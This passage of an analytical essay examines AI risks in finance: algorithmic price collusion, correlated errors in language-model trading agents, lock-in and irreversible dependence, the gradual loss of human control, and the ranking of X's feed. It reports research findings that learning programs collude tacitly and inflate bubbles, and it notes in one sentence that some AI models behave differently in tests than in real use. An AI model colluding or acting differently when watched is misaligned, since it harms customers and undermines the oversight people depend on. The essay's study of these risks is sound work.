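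Goldstein also describes a follow-up study in which the programs could plan ahead. When an asset's value rose, they bought together and pushed the price above that value, then sold to traders who had followed the trend. If that result holds up, this behavior is more worrying than timid trading because it adds bubbles and sudden reversals to a market that would otherwise move smoothly.

### How far do these results carry over?

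The most common objection is that the programs take far too long to learn. Calvano's programs needed about a million rounds. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Kevin Michael Frick (2026) points out that German petrol stations change prices about once an hour, and at that pace a million rounds would take more than a century. He tried a newer method that replaces the table with neural networks, so that each experience also updates the estimates for similar prices. It could reach collusive prices within about 50,000 rounds, or roughly six years of hourly changes. In 36% of his tests, the programs had learned punishments that made undercutting unprofitable. In the rest, undercutting typically raised profits, but only by hundredths of a percent. His simulated market was as simple as Calvano's, with two identical firms, steady costs and no new competitors.

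Trading is faster, but the simulations of trading also took longer, between about 20 million and 50 billion rounds. At a thousand rounds a second, the shortest would fit into one day on the New York Stock Exchange and the longest would take more than eight years of trading. Speed doesn't fully answer the objection, because the simulated traders know exactly what the asset is worth before they place each order, information that real traders don't get every millisecond.

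Firms could avoid the wait by training their programs in a simulator first, but the programs would then meet rivals they hadn't trained with. When Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn (2022) tested trained pricing programs against such rivals, collusion consistently broke down and the programs competed. Collusion held up better when the researchers restricted the range of strategies the programs could learn. This suggests that authorities should watch for firms that use the same training methods or buy from the same supplier. Dou and colleagues gave all their traders identical learning settings, which they say helps both kinds of collusion, though neither strictly requires it.

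Better design can also remove some of the effect. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) found that simple Q-learning programs can start cooperating because their experiments become linked, without learning a strategy of reward and punishment. The cooperation disappeared when the programs explored more carefully or estimated what their other options would have earned. A firm has reason to adopt these improvements if they raise its profits, but less reason if they lead to a price war.

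The objection about training time may not apply to language models, because they are already trained. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) put agents based on GPT-4 into a pricing game much like Calvano's. Within a few hundred rounds, the agents charged more than competing firms would, without being told to collude. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

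Stephanie Assad and colleagues found some evidence in real prices too, by studying German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available. According to Frick's summary, margins rose by almost a third over a couple of years where nearby competitors had both adopted the software, and hardly changed where only one had. The researchers had to infer which stations used it from changes in pricing behaviour, and they couldn't see what the programs had learned. There seems to be no comparable study of trading, since Goldstein says researchers lack data on which traders use which algorithms.

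Goldstein is less worried than most critics about the gap between simulations and markets. He argues that human subjects may behave differently in a laboratory, but programs don't react to being in an experiment, so the results should be credible. This addresses only one reason an experiment might mislead. A program will behave exactly as it did in the simulation only if the real market gives it the same information and opponents, and no simulation with two speculators matches a real market that closely. Even the claim that programs don't react to being in an experiment is doubtful for language models. Breeden cites evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use.

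Others object to the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how there can be a secret agreement without any agreement. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025), a study of learning algorithms in pricing, similarly concludes that the algorithms may just be pursuing a long-term goal, with no understanding of collusion or punishment. Both may be right, and this matters a great deal in court because regulators have traditionally looked for communication or intent, though customers pay the wider spread either way. Goldstein draws the opposite lesson from the lack of an agreement and thinks the rules may need to change.

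The experiments show that learning programs can keep profits high without communicating, so a lack of collusive messages between firms doesn't prove that their programs compete. The experiments don't measure how often this happens in markets with many traders who use different methods. Collusion broke down among unfamiliar rivals, which is a good reason to expect it less often in those markets.

### Will agents built on the same model trade alike?

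Traders can move together without cooperating, either by copying each other or by reacting separately to the same news in the same way. Language models make the second possibility more likely. If 50 firms build their agents on one model, all 50 agents start with the same associations between words and prices, so a misleading headline may cause them all to make the same mistake. Michael Clements of the US Government Accountability Office told Fortune (2025) that many AI models also train on the same data, and that if there are only a few major providers, large numbers of investors could buy or sell at once.

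A little statistics shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose *n* agents each estimate what a share is worth, with a typical error of *σ*, and the correlation between any two agents' errors is *r*. The typical error of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)r}$$

If 100 agents are each typically off by £1 and their errors are uncorrelated, their average is off by about 10p, because most of the errors cancel out. With a correlation of 0.3, it is off by about 55p. Adding more agents hardly helps, since the average of 10,000 would still be off by about 55p. If half of the original 100 switched to a second model whose errors were unrelated to the first's, the average would be off by about 40p. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) similarly argues that market rules may work well when traders make random mistakes but fail when they make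 the same ones.

How much a second model would help depends on whether its errors are unrelated to the first model's. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but large and accurate models made similar mistakes even when different companies had built them. The models weren't making trading decisions, but the results suggest that a firm can't count on getting an independent opinion just by changing supplier.

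Instructions seem to do more to make agents differ. Lopez Lira built a simulated stock market and told language-model agents to trade as value investors, momentum traders or market makers, which they did consistently. A value investor buys when the price falls below its estimate of the share's value, while a momentum trader sells because the price is falling, so a market with both has buyers in a decline. The simulation also showed how similar instructions could produce correlated trading. Real firms might well give their agents similar instructions, such as to cut risk when losses reach a limit.

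Another experiment gives a more reassuring picture of how the models trade by default. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) placed language models in a classic laboratory market where human traders tend to produce bubbles. The models kept prices close to the asset's true value and produced only mild bubbles. Their strategies also varied less than those of human traders. This similarity did little harm in a market where the agents could work out the right price, but it would be more dangerous if they all misjudged a share whose value nobody knew.

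Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee (2025), economists in the US Federal Reserve System, tested the other kind of herding, in which traders copy the crowd. Their language-model agents mostly relied on their own private information, more than people had in earlier experiments. But the researchers could get the agents to follow the crowd when that was the rational choice by explicitly telling them to maximise profit. Most trading firms would ask for profit, so the agents may act less independently in practice. All of these results come from older models, and newer ones could behave differently.

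In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched an experiment with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, described in BIS's *Project Logos* (2026). Language-model agents will manage investment portfolios in a simulated market, alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to see how the agents interpret information and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less correlated. They also plan to introduce stress and test possible interventions. Including rule-based managers is useful because ordinary programs herd too, and the comparison could show whether language models make herding worse. The project was still under way in late November, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Its results will apply most directly to investors deciding how to divide their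 money between assets, and less to market makers that revise quotes in milliseconds.

Jonathan Hall's warnings became more specific while he sat on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. His 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep* described two risks from trading programs based on neural networks. *BoE looks at AI and financial stability* (Financial Institutions News) summarises them as a brittle and highly correlated market, and programs whose incentives conflict with the public good. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In a November 2026 speech he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The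 simulations give some support to the warnings about collusion and volatility. The warning about liquidity rests more on what market makers already do, since programs with fixed rules also cancel their quotes when prices turn erratic.

Hall was describing what agents could do once firms gave them more authority. According to Business Quarter, the committee itself judged that month that agents still played a limited part in the most important financial functions. The committee also warned that agents could speed up the movement of deposits and investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond, even if every agent did what its owner intended.

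## How does integration create lock-in?

Most financial firms could probably still give up their AI agents easily. The same was once true of electronic order books and risk platforms, which became indispensable without anyone deciding that they should. Firms adopted them one at a time, each for its own reasons, and every adoption made the next more attractive.

### A model in which chance picks the winner

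The economist W. Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, analysed this process for two technologies, A and B, that each become more useful as more people adopt them. This can happen because suppliers learn from experience and fix faults, or because users benefit from sharing a standard. Adopters arrive one at a time and come in two types, R and S, with equal probability. R-types naturally prefer A and S-types prefer B, but both also gain from the number of earlier adopters, *n*:

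| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | $a_R + r\,n_A$ | $b_R + r\,n_B$ |
| S-type | $a_S + s\,n_A$ | $b_S + s\,n_B$ |

An S-type gives up its natural preference and takes A once

$$n_A - n_B > \frac{b_S - a_S}{s}$$

Once A's lead passes that threshold, both types choose A, so the lead can only grow. B takes the market if its lead passes a similar threshold.

Suppose A and B are risk platforms, with invented payoffs in millions of pounds. An R-firm values A at 10 and B at 5, an S-firm has the opposite values, and each earlier adopter adds 2 to what a platform is worth to the next firm. The threshold is 2.5, so a lead of three firms settles the contest. Here is one possible run:

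| Firm | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | R | S | R | R | S | R | R | S | S | S |
| Choice | A | B | A | A | B | A | A | A | A | A |
| A's lead | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The eighth firm would have preferred B on equal terms, but with five firms already on A and two on B, A is worth 5 + 2 × 5 = 15 to it and B is worth 10 + 2 × 2 = 14. If the same ten firms had arrived in reverse order, three S-firms would have come first and all ten would have chosen B. Before any firm arrives, each platform has an even chance of winning. A lead of one firm raises A's chance to two in three, and a lead of two raises it to five in six. On average, the winner is settled after nine adoptions.

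Intervention gets more expensive as the lead grows. Before the first adoption, a subsidy of just over 5 would have persuaded an R-firm to adopt B. After the tenth, the subsidy would have to exceed 17, and this minimum rises by 2 with every further adopter. In an earlier version of the article, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur noted that a government trying to keep both technologies in use would find it hard to set the subsidy, because a small one won't bring back the loser and a large one will drive out the winner.

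The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose all firms are alike, technology A is worth 10 plus 1 for every earlier adopter, and technology B is worth 8 plus 3 for every earlier adopter. The first firm chooses A, and so does every firm after it. The eleventh firm gets 20 from A, but it would have got 38 from B if the first ten had chosen B.

These results depend on strong assumptions. In the model, nobody owns either technology, so no supplier can sell B at a loss to build up a lead. The benefits of adoption also have to keep growing, because if they level off, both technologies can survive. Finally, adopters never switch, so the model explains why new firms keep joining a system but not what existing users would have to pay to leave.

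### Do inferior systems really persist?

Economists' debate about lock-in has centred on the standard typewriter layout, QWERTY, which the economic historian Paul David made the best-known example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). According to Arthur, Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 so that the type bars would jam less often. Employers then bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, and typists learned it because employers had the machines. Later typewriters didn't jam in the same way, but the layout stayed. In 1932 August Dvorak devised an alternative that he claimed was much faster, but hardly anyone switched.

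Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, re-examined the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. The main support for Dvorak's layout was a 1944 US Navy study, which reported speed gains of as much as 75% after retraining, according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*. But the Navy compared groups of typists who differed at the start. It also measured the Dvorak group's progress from the first day of training to the last, but used averages of the first four and last four days for the QWERTY group, which hid part of that group's progress. A 1956 study by the US General Services Administration found no advantage for Dvorak. The typists it retrained needed more than 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed.

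Employers' behavior is also a reason to doubt the Navy's figures. An employer with many typists could have retrained them on its own, and would have recovered the cost quickly if they had become 75% faster. Employers didn't do this, which suggests that the gain was small or nonexistent. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further and argues that QWERTY and its foreign variants were efficient adaptations to their users' needs.

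Liebowitz and Margolis seem to have the stronger argument. According to an encyclopedia entry on FindLaw, we are always locked in to something, such as eating and breathing, and economists should worry only when lock-in shuts out something better. QWERTY persisted, but it is a poor example of a system that persisted despite being worse. This doesn't refute Arthur's model, which shows only that a worse technology can win.

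The keyboard case is also a limited guide to systems that users can't leave independently. A typist can change keyboards without anyone else doing so, but a railway that changes its track gauge can't run trains onto its neighbours' lines. *Path Dependence* explains that a gauge is worth more to a railway when more connecting railways use it. Financial systems are often more like railways in this respect.

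### How firms come to depend on a system

A bank's credit model takes data from the account system and sends scores to the programs that set interest rates, credit limits and reserves. Suppose those programs reject anyone who scores below 620. A new model may rank applicants better but use a different scale, so that a cutoff of 620 now lets through twice as many bad loans. Before it can switch, the bank has to find and adjust every program that uses the score. Software engineers call this problem Hyrum's law, after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright. If a system has enough users, each of its observable features, including its mistakes, will have somebody relying on it. If another department starts a program at 2:15 a.m. because the old model delivers its results at 2, there may be no record of the connection. Language models are also hard to replace because instructions that engineers have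 tuned for one model may work less well on another.

Contracts extend this dependence to people outside the firm. An investor's agreement with a fund manager might require the fund's risk, as calculated by a named platform, to stay below a limit. The manager then needs the investor's consent to change platforms, and an investor who benefits from the old calculation has a reason to refuse. If a manager has 1,000 such contracts and gets consent for 98% of them, it still has to run the old platform for the other 20, possibly at close to the full cost. Replacing the interest-rate benchmark LIBOR posed this problem on a vast scale because it was written into loans and derivatives around the world.

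A firm that switches off its algorithms while its rivals keep using theirs is at a disadvantage. Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill (2022) studied races on the London Stock Exchange in which several fast traders try to trade against the same outdated quote, or to cancel it in time. They found about one race a minute in the shares of each large company, typically lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A market maker that slowed down by even a thousandth of a second would lose nearly all of these races. Ordinary investors seem to gain little from speed on that scale, but a firm that gave it up alone would lose profits to its rivals.

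The fallback can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. If a bank keeps six underwriters in case its credit model fails, someone will ask every year whether it still needs them. The underwriters who stay get less practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves people with the rare, difficult cases and takes away the routine ones they would have learned from. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of this in Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found growths in 28% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so differences between patients may explain some of the drop.

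Some skills survive automation better than others. When Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) switched off the automation in a flight simulator, airline pilots could still handle the controls well but had more trouble keeping track of their position and recognising failed instruments. A bank might likewise find that its former underwriters can still process an application but no longer notice what is odd about it. Skills may even start to disappear before AI is introduced. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that firms and workers will stop investing in abilities they expect AI to take over, which makes it harder to manage without AI later.

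### When does stopping pay?

Leaving a system is worthwhile if

$$h \times T > C$$

where *h* is the harm the system does each year after subtracting its benefits, *T* is the number of years it would otherwise keep running, and *C* is the one-off cost of stopping. For a typist who needs 100 hours to relearn the keyboard and would then save 25 hours a year, switching pays after four years.

The same calculation for a shared financial system can reverse as more firms come to depend on it. In this invented example, the system has ten years left to run:

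| | 20 firms | 200 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided, at £30m a year in total | £300m | £300m |
| Cost of stopping, at £5m per firm | £100m | £1,000m |
| Is stopping worthwhile? | Yes | No |

The break-even point is 60 firms. With 200 users, stopping the system costs more than the harm it causes, even though it is exactly as harmful as it was with 20.

This reversal depends on total harm staying the same as the system spreads. That might be true of a program that damages only one group of customers, but harm often grows with use. If every firm adds £1.5m of harm a year, 200 firms do £3,000m over the ten years, and stopping is still worthwhile. The answer then reverses only if the cost of stopping grows faster than the number of firms. For example, each pair of firms might also have to rebuild a connection between them, at £0.2m a pair. Twenty firms form 190 pairs, which brings the cost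 of stopping to £138m. With 200 firms there are 19,900 pairs, and the cost rises to £4,980m, well above the £3,000m of harm. Real firms rarely connect to all the others, so costs probably grow more slowly than this. Anyone who claims that a system has become too costly to remove should therefore have to show how both the harm and the cost of stopping have grown.

How long the system would otherwise run matters just as much. If the system with 200 users would run for another 40 years, even the fixed harm of £30m a year adds up to £1,200m, enough to justify the cost of £1,000m. A manager who expects to change jobs in three years will see only £90m of that harm.

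### Leaving together

Firms may stay on a shared platform because the others do, even when all of them would benefit from leaving together. Suppose 20 firms share a platform and each would gain £10m if they all left. A firm that left alone would be £8m worse off because of moving costs and lost business. A firm that stayed after all the others left would lose £4m, because it would have to support the platform by itself. If each firm expects the others to stay, they all stay and forgo £200m between them.

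A few commitments may be enough to get the firms to leave. If the gains and losses change in proportion to the number of firms that leave, a firm does better by leaving once it expects at least seven of the other 19 to leave. A regulator or trade association that secured commitments from seven firms could leave the rest to follow. The railways of the American South coordinated a similar switch in 1886. In February they agreed on a date, and over two days around the start of June their workers moved one rail three inches inward along more than 11,000 miles of track so that trains could run onto northern lines.

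Agreeing on a date to leave wouldn't be enough if the last firm on the platform could take customers from those that had left. If staying behind alone earned a firm £12m, every firm would want the others to leave while it stayed. The firms would then need a rule that binds all of them. Users of a social media feed can face a similar collective problem, since a person who leaves alone loses touch with everyone who stays.

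### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that a technology is easy to change early on, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time people know, so much depends on the technology that changing it has become slow and expensive.

The shared financial system can become locked in even if each decision to keep it is reasonable when it is made. Suppose that when 20 firms use it, experts think there is a one-in-five chance that it does £30m of harm a year, and that otherwise it does none. The expected harm over ten years is £60m. Stopping costs £100m, so the firms carry on. By the time the harm is certain, 200 firms depend on the system, and stopping would cost £1,000m. If ten years still remain, that is more than the £300m of harm that stopping would prevent, so the firms carry on again. They would have stopped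 at the start if they had known about the harm.

Collingridge's answer was to prefer technologies that are cheap to correct. The first 20 firms might together spend £10m on common data formats and a working fallback, which would cut the later cost of leaving to £1m per firm. If the harm then proved real, 200 firms could leave for £200m and avoid £300m of harm, a net saving of £100m. The chance of this is one in five, so the £10m buys an expected benefit of £20m. It can therefore be worth paying for an exit before anyone knows whether it will be needed, even though the money will probably be wasted.

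The dilemma is less severe when firms can run a small trial that reveals the harm early, or when better conversion tools make it easier to leave later. AI agents are probably still at the stage where they are fairly easy to remove, since hardly any British financial firms have given them broad autonomy, but ordinary trading algorithms passed that stage long ago.

### Can dependence become irreversible?

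In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, Meng and Chen (2026) model a market that becomes dependent on AI and has trouble reversing that dependence. AI traders in the model make correlated mistakes. When they push a company's share price down, the company becomes worth less, for instance because it has to pay more to borrow. AI systems later learn from those prices. Fund managers also fear for their jobs if they lose money with a method their peers don't use, so each manager who adopts AI puts pressure on the others to adopt it too. The more managers rely on AI, the worse their own judgement becomes.

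The strength of the feedback is

$$r = \frac{\phi\,\rho\,\beta}{\lambda'}$$

where *φ* is the share of investors using AI, *ρ* measures how similar their errors are, *β* is the effect of prices on the company's real value, and *λ′* is how far an order moves the price. A loss of £1 brings a further loss of *r*, then *r*², and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − *r*). Meng and Chen estimate that *r* lies between 0.15 and 0.35, so feedback would make extreme losses 18% to 54% larger.

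Once the pressure on managers passes some threshold, the market jumps to very high AI use. The main result is that reducing the pressure to just below that threshold doesn't reverse the jump, because the alternative, human judgement, has got worse in the meantime. The pressure has to fall much further. In a simulation with 500 investors, the move towards AI took about 8 simulated years and the return took more than 15. "Irreversible" here means that abandoning AI is harder and slower than adopting it. In one simulation that began with 10% of investors using AI, the share reached only about 40% after 20 simulated years.

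Meng and Chen support the model with the quarterly holdings of American investment managers, whose portfolios were about 12% more similar after 2016 than before. They acknowledge that quarterly data can't show traders herding within a day and that their estimate of *β* may partly reflect ordinary learning from prices. More importantly, they say the irreversibility result holds only if managers have lost their skills. Managers who have only moved their attention to other work could move it back quickly. Meng and Chen suggest using sudden losses of access to AI, such as Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT, to distinguish lost skills from shifted attention. That ban lasted about four weeks and came only months after ChatGPT's launch, so it can't reveal much about people who have relied on AI for years.

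The best objection is that lost skills can be relearned. In the fuller version of Meng and Chen's equation, a manager forgets a fixed share of her skill each period and gains some back through practice. Suppose she forgets 10% a year and full practice adds 10 points, which keeps her at 100. If she leaves 80% of the work to AI, practice adds only 2 points a year, and her skill falls to about 48 after ten years. If she then returns to full practice, it rises to about 82 after another ten. Whether her skill is falling or rising, it moves 10% closer each year to the level that her current amount of practice would sustain, so nothing in this equation makes relearning slower than forgetting. Meng and Chen use a simplified version for much of their analysis, and it has no term for recovery. Firms can also hire people who kept their skills, although this gets harder if the whole industry has stopped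 training them.

Meng and Chen also argue that this kind of market can't get stuck unless something lasting, such as skill, has deteriorated. That seems too strong. The 20 firms on the shared platform still had all their skills, but they were stuck because none of them wanted to leave first. A common exit date could free those firms, but it wouldn't help firms whose underwriters have forgotten how to assess a loan.

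In an article for the Systemic Risk Centre, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) argue that competition will leave firms unable to refuse AI. They expect banks that use it to gain an immediate advantage in trading, customer service and the management of risk and cash, so competitors will have to follow or risk losing customers and perhaps failing. They also write that the authorities can do little or nothing to slow the move towards autonomous systems.

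The first part of this argument is plausible, but the article has no adoption data to support it, and some of the largest financial firms reportedly still don't let AI decide trades on its own. The claim about the authorities is weaker. Competition forces a firm to match its rivals, which is why a rule that binds all of them can work. Banks, for example, could earn more for shareholders in good years by holding less capital, and each would feel pressure to do so if the others did, but regulators require all of them to hold a minimum. A similar rule could limit what agents may do without approval. It would be harder to enforce than a capital requirement, since supervisors would have to know what the agents were doing, and firms in one country would complain about competitors in another. These difficulties are serious, but they are far from enough to show that adoption is unavoidable.

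*Gradual Disempowerment* extends the argument about competition to society as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need people to work, buy things, pay taxes and fight. If AI fills these roles better, that need disappears. Companies that insist on human oversight lose to those that don't, and a government that lives off taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each change makes the others harder to resist, because companies that profit from AI can use the money to influence politics and culture. The result could be an effectively irreversible loss of human control, even if no AI system tries to seize power. According to the paper, nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

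This argument requires AI that can replace people in almost every role, but finance could become dependent on a few programs that are far less capable. The argument's weakest step is probably from losing work to losing control, because people could still own the companies and vote for the governments that run the AI, and could use those rights to change course. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people might stay rich while their share of economic influence shrinks, and that states have respected citizens' rights partly because they needed citizens' cooperation.

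Oil-rich countries are an imperfect test because their governments can also raise money without taxing much human work. Some of these governments are repressive, as the argument implies they would be. But Norway was already a well-established democracy when it discovered large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that the outcome may depend a good deal on which institutions are in place before governments stop needing their citizens' labour.

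## Why are social-media feeds hard to inspect and hard to give up?

Until 2016, Twitter and Instagram showed people posts from the accounts they followed, mostly with the newest first. Both companies then switched to ranked feeds, as Facebook had done earlier, and users no longer had a simple rule that explained why a certain post was at the top.

Giving up a ranked feed is different from giving up the platform. The ranking is hard to inspect, but a platform could go back to showing the newest posts first and keep all its accounts and connections. The network is hard for users to leave because they lose those connections when they delete the app.

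### How a feed picks the next post

X, formerly Twitter, is the best-documented example because it has published much of its code. To build a feed, it first gathers candidate posts. In 2023, it picked about 1,500 posts for each request from hundreds of millions. On average, half came from accounts the user followed and half from accounts they didn't.

To find suitable posts by strangers, the current system turns each user's history and each post into lists of numbers, then looks for posts whose numbers match the user's. Suppose the first number stood for cooking and the second for football. A user with (0.9, 0.2) and a recipe with (0.8, 0.1) would have a match score of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A football report with (0.1, 0.9) would score 0.27. The real lists are much longer, and their numbers don't have labels like "cooking".

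Next, a model predicts how the user will react to each candidate. Twitter's 2023 model, a neural network with about 48 million parameters, estimated the probabilities of ten reactions. X has since replaced it with a transformer (the type of network behind chatbots) adapted from the Grok language model. The documentation X (2026) published in May lists 15 reactions, including liking, replying, blocking the author and reporting the post. JOPR's blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, based on an AI-assisted reading of the August version of the code, puts the number at about sixty.

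The system then combines the predictions into one score:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

Here *pᵢ* is the predicted probability of reaction *i*, and *wᵢ* is the weight that the company gives to that reaction. Reactions that suggest annoyance have negative weights. Both the weights and the probabilities in this example are invented:

| | Weight | Friend's holiday photo | Stranger's political insult |
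|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 3% |
| Reply | 10 | 1% | 5% |
| Hide the post | −20 | 0.2% | 1% |
| **Score** | | **0.26** | **0.33** |

The photo scores 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.26, and the insult scores 0.03 + 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.33. The insult ranks first because the user is more likely to reply to it, and the formula counts an angry reply the same as a friendly one. If the company lowered the weight on replies from 10 to 8, the photo would rank first, with 0.24 to the insult's 0.23.

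Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and their colleagues collected posts from the X feeds of 715 American users and had an AI model identify the values each post expressed, according to NDTV's *Social Media Algorithms May Show Users Content That Goes Against Their Beliefs*. Posts in the Following feed, which contains only accounts the user has chosen, generally fitted the values users said they held, but the ranked For You feed tended to promote posts that didn't. People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with but often replied to things they disagreed with, so a system that treats replies as a sign of interest will show them more posts they disagree with. The comparison was observational, so it doesn't prove that replies caused the mismatch.

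X can still change the order of posts after computing each sum. JOPR reports that X multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75, which in the example would lower the insult's score to about 0.25 and put the photo first. A second post by the same author keeps only 62.5% of its score, and further posts keep less, down to a minimum of 25%.

Before scoring posts, X removes duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts. After scoring, it removes spam and violent content. These later filters are stricter for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the same post can reach its author's followers but be hidden from everyone else. X picks 50 posts and shows 35, so it has spares if the filters remove a few.

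### What the published code leaves out

When Twitter first released its code in March 2023, it also published, in a separate file, the weights its formula gave to likes, retweets and replies. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, thought the weights were the most important part, because no major platform had published its formula before. According to CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, a like counted half as much as a retweet, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered counted as much as 75. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* shows that Twitter soon cut the weight on replies to 13.5, so the first list was quickly out of date.

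Twitter withheld the trained models and their training data, citing privacy. Narayanan pointed out that without them, nobody outside the company could run the system to find out why it had recommended a certain post to a certain person. The technologist Anil Dash told Fortune (2023) that the release was "a political declaration in the form of a GitHub repo" (GitHub is a site where programmers share code).

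X published the code for its new Grok-based system in January 2026. According to PPC Land, X's owner, Elon Musk, promised updates every four weeks, but the next major one came almost four months later. Bessi (2026), in *xAI*, says that people could read the January code but not run it, because X had left out the trained model. In May, X added a program that runs the main steps and a small trained model to use with it. Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, reports that the August release was 10 to 15 times larger and included the weights.

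| | Twitter, 2023 | X, by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code for ranking | Mostly public | Public |
| Weights in the sum | In a separate file | In the code |
| Trained ranking model | Withheld | Small version only |
| Data on users | Withheld | Withheld |
| Systems that detect rule-breaking | Mostly withheld | Grok-based ones withheld |
| Labels on a user's own posts | Not shown | Shown to some users |

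The later release is clearly better, and it also makes some popular misreadings easier to correct. In the August code, a like has a weight of 0.5 and a report has a weight of −234. JOPR explains that these weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will like or report a post, not counts of what other people have done, so people were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports need a large weight because they are so rare. If the model predicts a 10% chance that a viewer will like a post and a 0.01% chance that they will report it, the like adds 0.05 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.023.

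The trained model matters more than any of these weights, because it supplies the probabilities. A reader of the code can find a rule that favours one party's posts, but a model may favour them just as much because it has learned from past behaviour that they get more replies, without any line of code that mentions politics. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* argues that X's preference for right-wing content is now in the model in this way. The argument is plausible, but no one can confirm it from the code. Narayanan notes that two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data, so even a complete release of the code would leave out much of what determines the feed.

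Outsiders also can't tell whether X runs the code it has published. Researchers trained and ran the scoring system before the August release, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). That shows the code works, but not that X runs it. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Musk promised in July to let third parties check that the live system matches the public code. Such a check would have to be repeated, because the system keeps changing. In October, Musk announced new models to predict how long people will look at a post and whether they will read it to the end. He didn't say how much influence the models would have or whether all users already had them, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*.

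Most users would probably find information about their own posts more useful than code. A new page called Under the Hood lets some users see whether X has applied labels such as "spam" that limit a post's reach, but they can't find out why a Grok-based system applied them. In September, X added notices about posts it had withheld in a country for legal reasons, according to Infobae's *X de Elon Musk lanza función para avisar a usuarios* (2026).

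### What keeps people on a platform

Users who are dissatisfied with an open-source program can usually copy the code and run their own version. A reader commenting on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* (2026) argued that this wouldn't work for X, because a social network's value is its users, who don't come with the code.

For "When Product Markets Become Collective Traps", a paper first circulated in 2023, the economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to deactivate an app for four weeks while other students at their university kept using it. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. Economists would usually conclude from these amounts that the apps were making their users much better off.

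The researchers then asked about a deactivation that would include nearly everyone at the university. The average TikTok user would have paid $28 for this, and the average Instagram user $10. Quitting TikTok alone is worse than using it along with everyone else, but users may be better off if nobody has it. The 20 firms were stuck on a shared platform for the same reason.

Users differed widely around these averages. About 64% of TikTok users and 48% of Instagram users were worse off because the app existed, so a ban would have hurt a large minority of TikTok users and about half of Instagram users. The students also had to imagine a campus without TikTok, which none of them had experienced. If everyone had moved to a similar app, they might have ended up in the same trap.

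Habit also keeps people on these apps. In 2018 Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Several weeks after the payments ended, those users still spent about 22% less time on Facebook's mobile app than a comparison group. Part of the payment people would demand to leave seems to reflect a habit that weakens once they have left.

Since December 2025, Australian law has required large platforms to keep under-16s from having accounts, and the platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first weeks. Because the law covers all of them, a child who loses an account is less likely to be the only one in the class without one. But the number of accounts doesn't show how many children stopped using the platforms, because one person can have several accounts and children can lie about their age.

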